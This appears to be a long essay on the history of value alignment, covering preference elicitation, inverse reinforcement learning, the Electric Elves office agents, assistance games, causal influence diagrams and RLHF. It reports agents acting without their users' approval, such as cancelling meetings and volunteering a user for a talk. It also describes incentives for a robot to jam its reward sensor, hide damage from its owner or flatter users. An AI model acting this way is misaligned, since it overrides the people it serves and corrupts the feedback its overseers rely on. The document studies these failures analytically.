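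In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) applied the Bayesian approach to observed choices instead of answers to questions. They worked with utilities over outcomes in decision trees, not rewards in a Markov decision process. The program starts with a distribution over utility functions, and each observed choice shifts the distribution towards functions that would explain it. In the testing example, suppose patients pick the option that is better for them 90% of the time. If a patient declines the test, the probability that she mainly fears a miscarriage rises from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

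A distribution over utility functions records how much the program still doesn't know, which a single reward does not. It also gives low probability to a reward of zero everywhere, since few people in a realistic population care about nothing. But when two utility functions predict the same choices in every situation observed, the data cannot change their relative probability, which then depends entirely on the starting distribution.

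### Stable preferences and consistent answers

Asking and watching both assume that the user has a utility function to find. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledged problems with this assumption. Different elicitation techniques produce very different utilities from the same person. People need training before they can answer, and a significant percentage still contradict themselves. The order of the questions also matters. Research published in 1998 found that lowering the probability in a gamble step by step led to different final utilities than alternating between high and low values.

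The utilities people report also differ systematically depending on whether they adjust the probability in the gamble or the certain outcome. Researchers studying medical decisions traced much of the gap to how people overweight losses and distort probabilities, and they proposed formulas to correct for both.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as letting 400 die. A patient's answer about a test might likewise depend on whether the doctor mentions the 99% of pregnancies that continue or the 1% that end.

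A program can cope with random mistakes. Boutilier's model allows for a 3% chance of error in each direction and can repeat an important question. In the testing example, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and raises the value of the answer from 5.4 to about 6.6, not counting the burden of asking. Repetition doesn't correct errors caused by framing, because framing biases every answer in the same direction. If the wording makes 10% of patients misjudge what they want, they will give the same wrong answer each time, and the answer is still worth 5.4.

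Short interviews may be more vulnerable to this than long ones. A decision analyst's cross-checks can expose a contradiction, but an adaptive program rarely finds one because it skips questions whose answers seem predictable. A designer could use one of the six hours saved to ask the important questions again in different words.

Preferences can also change. Boutilier's model keeps the user's utility function fixed, and he lists utilities that change over time as a challenge for later work. Chajewska and colleagues used the same 51 utility functions for patients of every age because their database was too small to vary them by age. They also mention that women who know a child with Down's syndrome tend to rate having one as less desirable, so experience can change a person's utilities. They describe putting a probability on a person's future change of mind as "more philosophically controversial".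 Doing so raises the question of whether the program should serve the preferences a user has when she decides or those she will have when she lives with the result.

Watching avoids misleading questions but depends on the person choosing well. If a Lumiere user did not know a shortcut, a program that assumed she was choosing optimally would infer that she liked long series of commands, and might hide the shortcut. To avoid such errors, the program needs a correct model of what she knows and how she makes mistakes, but the usual models are much simpler. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models, all of which essentially assume that a person's behaviour is optimal apart from some noise, and concludes that they are wrong in most situations.

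Later work has defined these problems more precisely but has not solved them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity of the reward from error in the model of behaviour, and describe the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour as very complex. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still call the problem "inherently ill-posed". They accept that many rewards will fit the behaviour, and propose a rule for choosing an "average" policy among those the rewards would lead to in a new setting. Under such a rule, the robot might bring dinner to the woman with the broken heater in the sitting room on some evenings and in the kitchen on others.

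Many current systems learn from people's comparisons between two samples of behaviour, an approach closer to INCA than to Ng and Russell's algorithms. A comparison can reveal preferences about things the person has never done, which removes some of the ambiguity, but the program still needs a model of how people choose. If people consistently prefer the sample that looks better over the one that would serve them better, more comparisons will make the program more confident in the wrong utilities.

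## Electric Elves: office agents that acted for their users

INCA and LookOut could leave the final decision to a user at the screen. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using agents that often had to decide while their users were away. Each researcher in the project, called Electric Elves, had a software proxy named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday rescheduled its user's meetings, volunteered her for talks, ordered her lunch and posted her location on a web page. It contacted her through her workstation, a mobile phone or a palmtop computer with a GPS receiver.

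*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) reports that the system ran around the clock from 1 June 2000. Ten people used it heavily between then and December, according to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). Their proxies monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings postponed or cancelled, and the proxies usually made at least half of the postponements without asking the user.

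The proxies also held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Each proxy bid by stating whether its user was able and willing to speak. The software picked the speaker in five of the seven auctions. A person picked the speaker in the other two, once because of a first-time visitor. One winning bid described the user as willing but not able.

Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually predict this better than Friday, but asking interrupted her, and if she didn't answer, her colleagues could be left waiting. *Adjustable autonomy* is the problem of choosing when an agent should hand a decision to a person and when it should decide alone.

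### Two decision trees and a time-out

In the first design, Friday learned from its user's past answers. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes two decision trees, each a series of tests that ends in a recommendation. One used eleven attributes, such as the user's seniority, her location and the number of people attending, to predict what she would want done about a meeting. The other used twelve attributes to predict whether she would let Friday act without asking. During training, Friday proposed an action, and the user corrected it if necessary and said whether Friday should ask in similar cases.

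Five people tried this for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of the more experienced users. One user's proxy stopped making errors after ten meetings, and he gave it full autonomy. The other user tended to choose something different each time, so his proxy kept making mistakes and he gave it no autonomy. Both decisions seemed sensible given the proxies' records.

A problem appeared when users didn't reply. If Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited for her indefinitely, and her colleagues gathered for a meeting without hearing whether she was coming. The researchers added a time-out, so that Friday acted alone if she had not answered within five minutes. Performance improved, but once the system was running day and night it made four serious errors:

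| What Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Milind Tambe's meeting with the division director | It generalised too far from a few examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting on behalf of David Pynadath | The time-out forced it to choose, and it chose wrongly |
| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
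| Volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give | It generalised too far, and the time-out let it act on the result |

The time-out gave the decision back to Friday in exactly the cases where Friday had learned that the user should decide. The trees also predicted what a user would probably choose without considering how much a mistake would matter. If a user would want to cancel in 80% of similar cases, the tree's output is to cancel. But if wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director is ten times as bad as a correct cancellation is good, then by LookOut's formula Friday should cancel only when the probability that the user wants to is above about 91%, so it should not cancel here.

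The repeated postponements were a different kind of error. Each five-minute delay may have been reasonable on its own, but almost 50 of them added up to about four hours, and one long postponement would have been far less trouble. Scerri and colleagues thought decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all these problems, but only from a very large amount of training data.

### Asking, taking over and buying time

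The second design replaced the trees with a Markov decision process. Friday now planned a sequence of actions, which Scerri et al. call a *transfer-of-control strategy*. Friday could hand the decision to the user, take it back, or change the arrangements with the user's colleagues, usually by postponing the meeting to gain time.

Suppose a decision is worth 10 if the user makes it and 6 if Friday does. She replies in time with probability 0.5, and the wait costs 1 whether or not she replies. If Friday acts at once, the expected utility is 6. If it asks first and decides for itself when no answer comes, the expected utility is

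0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7,

so it should ask. More generally, asking is better when the probability of a reply, multiplied by the 4 points that the user's judgement adds, is greater than the cost of waiting. Here that means a probability above 0.25.

That probability depended heavily on where the user was. Users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and an hour to answer one on a palmtop. They took about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a talk. If a user is equally likely to reply at any moment, as Scerri and colleagues assume, the chance of an answer within five minutes is about 63% at her desk and 8% on the palmtop. With the numbers above, asking is worth about 7.5 at her desk and 5.3 on the palmtop, where Friday should act at once, so a fixed five-minute time-out can't suit both situations.

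Postponing a meeting to give the user time to reply is worthwhile when Friday's own judgement is poor. Suppose the user has only her palmtop, and a one-hour postponement lowers utility by 3 in total but raises the chance of a reply to 63%. If Friday's decision is worth 6, postponing yields about 5.5, so Friday should act at once. If its decision is worth only 1, because the meeting is important and Friday is very uncertain about what she wants, postponing yields about 3.7 and is better than acting at once.

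Scerri and colleagues also worked out when an agent should take a decision back. If each further minute of waiting does the same harm and the user is always equally likely to reply, the prospects after ten minutes of silence are the same as at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. Taking over makes sense when the harm from waiting accelerates, as it does once people have assembled in a room. In their model, for a small meeting with the user in her office, leaving the decision with her for good scores −277, acting at once scores 14.8, and asking her before taking over scores 41.9. These scores depend on the researchers' assumption that the harm from waiting rises exponentially.

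No single strategy is best in every situation. Postponing a meeting helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because users who answer quickly don't need the extra time and those who never answer won't use it. The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of these groups the best strategy transferred control more than once.

### Friday's reward

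Friday's decision process had 2,800 states for each meeting. They recorded such things as the time left, the user's location, whether she had answered and how often the meeting had already moved. In each state Friday could ask her, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether she would attend. The reward had four parts:

- the value of the meeting, plus an extra amount if the user attended
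- a penalty for keeping the other people waiting
- a penalty for rescheduling
- a penalty for contacting the user, which was higher for a phone message than for a box on her screen.

Friday could not observe the user's intentions directly, so the designers used the user's location as a proxy. Someone who is still away from the department just before a meeting will probably be late. The model also treated the user's answers as reliable. If she asked for a 15-minute postponement, it assumed that she would arrive on time for the new start, which is optimistic for most people who are running late.

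As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of states in which Friday asked the user rose and then fell, although they had expected changes in the reward to make Friday more or less independent. When the penalty is low, a mistaken postponement does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. It can also decide alone when the penalty is very high, because postponing is then clearly wrong. Friday needs the user's opinion most when the penalty is moderate.

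The speaker auctions turned out not to need the decision process. The meetings were much alike and bids arrived in a similar pattern each time, so the same strategy was always best. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then took over, and tested both on the records of three auctions. Under the decision process, the auctions closed with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. Under the short program, they closed with 26%, 20% and 23% left. For this regular task, the simple rule did almost as well and was presumably much easier for its users to predict.

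### Results after the redesign

Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four serious errors. Most of the remaining mistakes were minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings because the proxies passed on the news. They also came to rely on the proxies to order lunch, and the owner of a local Subway restaurant said he might have to start marketing to computers.

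This is good evidence that the second design was usable, and Scerri and colleagues report that a number of people adopted the system for daily use only after the change. It is weaker evidence that its decisions were good. The researchers knew about the four errors when they wrote the new reward, and they directly prevented one by giving a fourth postponement an infinite penalty. They didn't run the two designs side by side or compare the group with one that had no agents. They concede that users' opinions were too subjective to show whether Friday's decisions were the best available.

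### Prohibitions inside a decision process

Some users wanted more control than a reward function gave them. They knew things about themselves that the designers did not, for example that they would always answer a question when at their desk, but they could hardly express this knowledge as transition probabilities. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) let users add safety constraints, and presented the method as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call for agents that avoid harm.

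A user could forbid a state, forbid an action in certain states, require a state, or require an action. Some users barred Friday from moving a meeting to noon, to keep their lunch hour free. Others barred it from acting without asking in particular circumstances. Friday's policy had to give forbidden states probability zero and required states probability one.

The algorithm extends the usual method of solving a Markov decision process. That method gives each state a single number, its expected utility. Pynadath and Tambe's gives it three entries:

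⟨*F*, *N*, *U*⟩,

where *F* records whether there is any chance of breaking a prohibition from that state, *N* lists the requirements Friday is certain to meet, and *U* is the expected utility. In choosing an action, Friday first avoids prohibited outcomes, then meets as many requirements as it can, and considers utility only to decide between actions that are equal in both respects. No amount of utility can therefore buy a breach of a prohibition.

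Prohibitions also limit what Friday may do in earlier states. Suppose a user forbids Friday to do anything but ask her during the last five minutes before a meeting, and also forbids it to ask her while she is in the lecture hall. If she is there during those five minutes and the matter is still undecided, every option is forbidden, including waiting. So Friday must prevent this situation, for example by settling the matter earlier, even if the chance that she will go to the lecture hall is only one in a thousand. Two rules meant to keep her in control could therefore lead Friday to decide without her.

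Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the computed policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if and only if *F* is false in its starting state. A similar result holds for requirements. The agent can detect conflicting constraints in advance and tell the user.

The proof applies to the decision process's model of the world, in which only Friday's own actions change the meeting time. In practice, a colleague's proxy, whose user does not mind working through lunch, could still move the meeting to noon. A rule can also protect only what the model includes. Friday can obey a rule about meeting times because it records them, but it has no record of whether the director is annoyed.

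Weld and Etzioni's planner could always satisfy its dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing. Doing nothing is not a safe option for an office proxy, because its silence leaves people waiting in a room. The new algorithm also does not solve the problem of absolute prohibitions under uncertainty. If every available action carries some risk of a forbidden outcome, *F* is true for all of them, and a 1% risk counts the same as certainty. The algorithm then picks whichever action meets more requirements or has the higher utility, even if that action is more dangerous. Friday can at least warn its user that no safe policy exists.

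The constraints reduced the computation, whereas Weld and Etzioni had worried about how much computation it would take to search for the best plan. The researchers pooled all the users' rules, which gave ten distinct constraints, and applied them to a version of the problem with 2,760 states. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of the states and cut the time needed to find a policy by 28%. In a larger version, they cut it by 53%. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, and many strategies satisfied even all ten, so Friday still needed utilities to choose among the remaining strategies.

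Users also have to think of each prohibition before the agent causes trouble. Zhang, Durfee and Singh later gave the agent some of this work in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. When their agent can't find a policy whose side effects are all known to be safe, it asks the user about as few of the uncertain side effects as possible.

### Colleagues, habits and privacy

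An unanswered question from LookOut did little harm, because the program could apologise and disappear. Unanswered questions caused much more trouble in a working office, and the researchers discovered how much only when colleagues were left waiting. Even the second design treated each decision separately. Friday did not allow for the fact that a user who received several questions at once was less likely to answer any of them promptly. It also did not consider that another proxy might be about to postpone the same meeting, which would make it unnecessary to disturb her.

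Friday's mistakes mostly affected people other than its user. The 50 postponements inconvenienced the others at the meeting, and because Friday had learned its rule only from the user's own choices, nothing ensured that the rule would take them into account. The redesigned reward included their time, so Friday no longer aimed to maximise its user's utility alone. Scerri and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the team's expected utility. Friday might therefore interrupt a user who would rather keep six people waiting than answer her phone. That seems right for an office, but somebody had to decide how much her colleagues' time was worth compared with her own.

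The developers chose the numbers, giving the penalty for rescheduling a weight of 2, the penalty for keeping people waiting a weight of 1, and a meeting without the user a value of 0.25. They then varied each number and counted how often the resulting policy asked, postponed or made an announcement. Small changes around the chosen settings made little difference, although the policy was much more sensitive around some other settings. This shows that the weights did not have to be exact, but not that they matched what anyone in the office wanted. Scerri and colleagues don't describe eliciting them with standard gambles or any other method.

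The developers also set the weights largely for themselves. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* describes how Tambe and his group used themselves as guinea pigs. Three of the four errors affected Tambe and Pynadath, who noticed them, understood the cause and could rewrite the program. A user in another department could only have used the constraints or switched Friday off. The Elves project hardly tested the case in Shapiro and Shachter's proof, which starts from the utility function of a user who may be nothing like the designer. That proof appeared at the same 2002 symposium as a paper on the Elves.

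Users felt they had less privacy when an agent tracked them and continually posted their location, and they worried about the security of the credit card numbers it used to buy lunch. The reward had no term for either concern. The web page that showed users' locations was still popular because it saved people the trouble of looking for one another, though it exposed the person being found.

Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case their proxy decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Friday's reward counted this as an improvement, since nobody had to wait, but it did not count the effort users made to adapt to the agent.

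In their retrospective *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) say they designed the project to study how software agents coordinate with each other. They did not anticipate research issues such as adjustable autonomy, privacy and the social norms of an office.

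## How the phrase "value alignment" returned after 2014

Shapiro and Shachter put "value alignment" in the title of their 2002 paper, but few researchers picked it up. The paper had only 18 citations when someone counted them some time after October 2020. By then the phrase was familiar for other reasons. Stuart Russell had used it in 2014, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, had adopted the word "alignment".

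### Russell, MIRI and the word "alignment"

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited comments. Russell (2014) replied on 14 November with *Of myths and moonshine*. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford quoted, he urged researchers to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He added that they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. In December CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, reported his argument in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

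MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same weeks. On 23 October, drafts of its research agenda still used its older term, "Friendly AI". On 18 November, MIRI replied to the Edge discussion in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). By 20 November, the drafts used "aligned AI", and the agenda came out under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

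These dates are consistent with MIRI having taken the word from Russell's comment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI instead remembers Russell suggesting the term directly to MIRI before anyone was using it in public. MIRI left out "value" so that people would not think that learning human values was the whole problem. But someone who asked Russell about it at an event reported that he denied coining the name.

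The two accounts are compatible, since a person can recommend a word without having invented it. Both are recollections, and the drafts are firmer evidence, but the drafts only show when MIRI changed its wording. Earlier versions had already described systems "reliably aligned with the intentions" of their programmers.

Shapiro and Shachter used the phrase twelve years before Russell, but there is no known evidence that their paper influenced him. He might have come across it, because he was working on partly written agent programs and inverse reinforcement learning at about the time Shapiro was developing Icarus. But in lecture slides on "value misalignment", Russell names Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and King Midas as antecedents instead. "Value" and "alignment" are ordinary words, and two people could easily have combined them independently.

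The phrase also came back with a wider meaning, since Russell wrote about human values in general, while the user in the 2002 paper is one person. This difference was easy to lose in practice. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), AI researchers who were pressed on what they meant by "value-aligned AI" typically answered "the user's values", meaning roughly what an economist calls preferences. This is close to how the decision analysts had used the idea.

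One participant in the forum discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* thought the new name could help MIRI get a hearing in companies and universities, where people might care whether a modified program still pursued its objective even if they didn't worry about the fate of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, adopted "alignment" in 2015, and a research forum with the word in its name opened in 2018. Russell himself moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control". Most people who now say "AI alignment" probably got the term at least partly from MIRI.

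### Friendly AI

MIRI started working on the problem around the same time as Shapiro and Shachter. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, describes how Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build safe advanced AI. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*. His 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that a very powerful system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, whereas a standard gamble measures what someone prefers now.

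The two lines of work shared some theory, since researchers on existential safety in this period increasingly modelled AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, as decision analysts did. But Yudkowsky was thinking about machines far more capable than their makers, while Shapiro was thinking about a car that could take six actions and observe six other cars.

No citation in either direction is known. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, compiled around 2012, lists *Creating Friendly AI* and dozens of later works but not the 2002 paper. The omission is only weak evidence that the compiler had never heard of Shapiro and Shachter, because the list was limited to works on AI risk. It left out most writing on machine ethics and would also have left out a proof about delegating to a device with a few sensors.

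### When the literature took off

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the field "started publishing in earnest around 2015". They found 734 papers in the Scopus database and kept 128 after screening. They then inspected 75 more from the bibliographies of those 128 and kept 44.

The method could easily miss early work. It covered only the final published versions of English-language papers that Scopus had tagged as computer science, up to November 2023, so it left out preprints and forum posts, where some of the discussion took place. McKinlay and colleagues excluded papers that used "values" in a sense that was neither social nor ethical, which could rule out a paper about utilities and rewards. A paper also had to try to define value alignment, a phrase hardly anyone used in the 1990s. When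 adding papers from bibliographies, they favoured those that were highly cited or clearly relevant to the citing paper, so one with 18 citations was unlikely to be added.

The review is therefore good evidence of when research under this name took off, but weak evidence of when research on the problem began. McKinlay and colleagues also found that authors disagree about what "value alignment" means, and that some don't define it. They themselves define it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. A smaller group of authors treats it as coordinating objective functions, which is much closer to the 2002 paper. McKinlay and colleagues think this usage probably comes from a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

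### Assistance games

That paper, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, changed what the agent knows. Shapiro and Shachter's designer works out the user's expected utilities in advance and gives the agent a finished reward. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the simplest kind of *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same environment and try to maximise the same total reward, but only the person knows what the reward is, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that the robot is never shown its rewards, so when the game ends it may still be uncertain how well it has done.

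Russell had sketched part of this idea in slides headed "Value alignment", where he proposed that a machine start with a broad probability distribution over what people want and therefore explore cautiously.

The cleaning robot can show the difference. Suppose it does not know whether its owner cares about her vase. A broken vase may lower her utility by 30 or by nothing, with equal probability. The other numbers are as before:

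| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if she treasures the vase | 3 | 7.7 |
| Utility if she does not care about it | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 7.85 |

The robot should begin by working carefully. If it could find out which kind of owner she is, it would work carefully for one kind and fast for the other. The average would then be 8.35, so the information is worth 0.5.

A designer with the same doubt could follow the 2002 method and deduct 7.5, half the full penalty, for each bump. This robot would also work carefully. But if it later saw the owner sweep the vase into a bin, its penalty would stay at 7.5 and it would keep working carefully, whereas a robot in an assistance game would speed up.

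The person's behaviour changes too, because she knows the robot is learning from her. Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the vase has time to clean one corner before she leaves. Cleaning the dirtier corner is worth 1 to her, and cleaning the corner with the vase is worth 0.6. If she cleans the dirtier one, the robot stays careful and her total is 1 + 8 = 9. If she cleans briskly around the vase, the robot sees that she isn't worried about it and works fast, so her total is 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she is acting only for herself, so a program using it might conclude that she minds dust more near the vase than elsewhere.

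In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell calls such behaviour pedagogic and shows that it can be much more efficient than having the robot learn by imitation, but it requires the robot to interpret the lesson as the person intended. In one setting, a person tells a robot which of several options to try, without yet knowing which is best. The pair can do as well as possible if she uses her instructions purely as a code for what she has learned, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them by a different rule.

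Before 2016, Chajewska's and Boutilier's interviewing programs had already started from uncertainty about utilities. Hadfield-Menell describes assistance games as computationally similar to the partially observable Markov decision processes that Boutilier used. Assistance games differ in two main ways. The robot acts while it is still learning, whereas the earlier programs finished interviewing the patient before giving her a recommendation. The person is also a second player with her own strategy.

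Staying uncertain also gives the robot a reason to accept supervision, since the person knows something it needs. This works only if the robot's model includes what she cares about. For example, a robot with no concept of a vase can't be uncertain about what the vase is worth. The dissertation studies a robot that takes orders from a person and can do better than she would only by sometimes departing from them. If its model omits something she cares about, it may keep making occasional bad choices, however long it watches her.

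Hadfield-Menell also proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that optimises any fixed but incomplete version of someone's preferences can cause that person arbitrarily large losses. This happens because the things it counts and the things it omits draw on the same resources. A robot scored only on clean floors would keep using the owner's time, electricity and shelf space for ever smaller gains in cleanliness. The 2002 guarantee depends on structural alignment, which is meant to exclude this case, so failing to check that condition properly could allow large losses.

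### Causal influence diagrams

In 2019 researchers at DeepMind began to use influence diagrams for such checks. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) took Howard and Matheson's diagrams, required the arrows to represent causes, and asked what an agent would gain by observing or controlling each node.

They use *d-separation*, a test on the arrows that shows when one variable gives no further information about another, given what we already know. Structural alignment means that the agent's action gives no further information about the user's utility once we know the features the reward depends on.

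In the cleaning robot example, arrows run from speed to bumps, from bumps to the vase, and from the vase to the owner's utility. Knowing about a bump blocks that path. If faster bumps are also harder, another arrow runs directly from speed to the vase, and the condition can fail.

The diagram can also reveal a failure that is easy to miss in words. Suppose half the rooms are cluttered, and a bump always breaks the vase in a cluttered room and never in a clear one. Working fast, the robot bumps into something 40% of the time in either kind of room. Working carefully, it does so 4% of the time in cluttered rooms and never in clear ones. A fast bump therefore breaks the vase half the time, while a careful bump always does, because the careful robot bumps into things only in cluttered rooms. The right penalty is 15 for a fast bump and 30 for a careful one. The robot still seems to satisfy the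 verbal definition of structural alignment, because its speed affects the vase only by causing bumps.

In the diagram, arrows run from both speed and clutter to the bump. Under d-separation, knowing a common effect connects its causes, so given the bump, speed is a clue about clutter and therefore about the vase. The designer can fix the reward by making it depend on speed or clutter as well as on bumps.

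Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the agent's utility, ignoring any observations that are useless for the decision. The bumper switch feeds into the robot's reward, so a robot able to jam the switch could gain by doing so. Shapiro and Shachter used surrogate features to make the user's interests visible to the agent, and an agent able to tamper with any of those features could gain in the same way.

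Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. The test shows that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers, not that it exists or is strong. It also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and the diagram is correct. For example, a designer who left clutter out of the diagram would find nothing wrong with the cleaning robot.

Everitt and colleagues cite three works by Shachter: his 1998 method for finding irrelevant observations, his 1995 paper with Heckerman on decision theory and causation, and a 2010 chapter by the same pair on the value of controlling a variable. These citations are better evidence of influence than anything that links Shapiro and Shachter to Russell. They show decision analysis reaching later alignment research through its general tools. Everitt and colleagues do not mention the 2002 paper, which had applied decision analysis to the same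 problem.

### The pointers problem

A diagram that includes the user's utility has to include the things she values, and someone has to know what those are. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that this is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. People value things they infer rather than sense, such as trees or the happiness of strangers. Wentworth describes these as latent variables in a person's model of the world, and asks what, if anything, they correspond to in the world or in a machine's model of it.

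In the mismatch that Schoppers and Shapiro described in 1997, the robot could not observe safety and throughput, but its users presumably could, for example by counting blocked doorways in the corridor. Wentworth considers more severe cases, in which the person cannot observe what she values either. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and never learn whether he is.

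Wentworth's first example is a program that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. If a massacre in one world doesn't appear in the pictures, she won't rank that world lower because of it. If it appears only in photographs of news reports, the program may learn that she wants massacres kept out of the news. Similarly, a cleaning robot whose owner rated photographs of the room might learn to turn the cracked side of the vase to the wall.

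Wentworth then considers asking her to rank the machine's actions directly. This resembles the last resort in the 2002 approach, where the reward depends on the full record of actions and observations. He argues that direct ranking can fail because she may be unable to work out all of an action's consequences, her picture of the world may be inaccurate, or the action may not fit into that picture at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's.

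The expectation E[*U* | *x*] in the 2002 proof raises the same difficulty, because someone has to supply the probabilities. Wentworth argues that a person's expected utility is defined only within her own model. A machine that adopts her model may make bad predictions, and one that uses a better model may contain nothing that matches what she values. For example, no sensor or surrogate will help if the owner wants to please the ghost of the grandmother who left her the vase.

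The problem is slight for the vase, since owner and designer can both recognise one. Wentworth accepts that some concepts are like this, and thinks even an alien intelligence would recognise trees as a recurring pattern. "Safety" is harder, since an observer can count accidents but not the near misses that nobody noticed, which the user may also want to avoid.

### More than one principal

In 2026, LaCroix took the economists' principal-agent model, which had been the starting point of the 2002 paper, and extended it to many principals. On this account, misalignment can arise because the system's objective is a poor stand-in for the real one, because people lack information about the system, or because the people it affects want different things.

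Shapiro and Shachter worried about information the agent lacked, because their agent could not perceive what the principal cared about. LaCroix mostly has in mind a principal who cannot see what the agent is doing or why. An owner could set her robot's reward perfectly and still be unable to verify from outside that the robot was pursuing it.

LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there. Since nobody can observe all crime, the software learns from records of arrests. Suppose two districts have 100 crimes each, and the police make arrests for 30 of the crimes in the district they patrol heavily and 10 in the other. The first district appears three times as dangerous, so the software sends the patrols back there, and the next year's records look the same. This is also a failure of structural alignment, because the number of arrests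 for a given amount of crime depends on where the software sends the police.

People in the heavily patrolled district don't use the software and have little power to correct it. LaCroix distinguishes those who build, sell or use a system from those it affects, and expects the worst cases to occur when these are different people. LaCroix's argument that a system cannot be aligned with "the values of humanity" is less convincing, because it defines these values as the preferences everyone shares and finds hardly any. A designer could instead give each person's preferences a weight, as the Electric Elves researchers did when they counted colleagues' time. But somebody would have to choose the weights, so LaCroix's conclusion that alignment is partly a question of governance still holds.

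Today's language-model assistants mostly leave those weights implicit. LaCroix considers reinforcement learning from human feedback the most notable current method. People judge samples of a system's output, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the system to produce output that the reward model scores highly. LaCroix objects that this method targets people's average preferences and obscures real disagreements.

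The reward model is an explicit numerical function, but it is not a utility function in the decision analysts' sense. Decision analysts derive a utility function from one user's choices between gambles, whereas the reward model combines the judgements of many people, most of them strangers to the user. It may also reward what people like to hear. Hu uses sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, as an example of how what a user prefers can differ from what is good for her.

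LookOut looked up four utilities each time it decided whether to open a calendar. Everitt and colleagues note that a system that does all its learning in training then runs a fixed policy and receives no reward. It may still behave as if it were maximising its training reward, but it contains no table of utilities that a user could open and correct.
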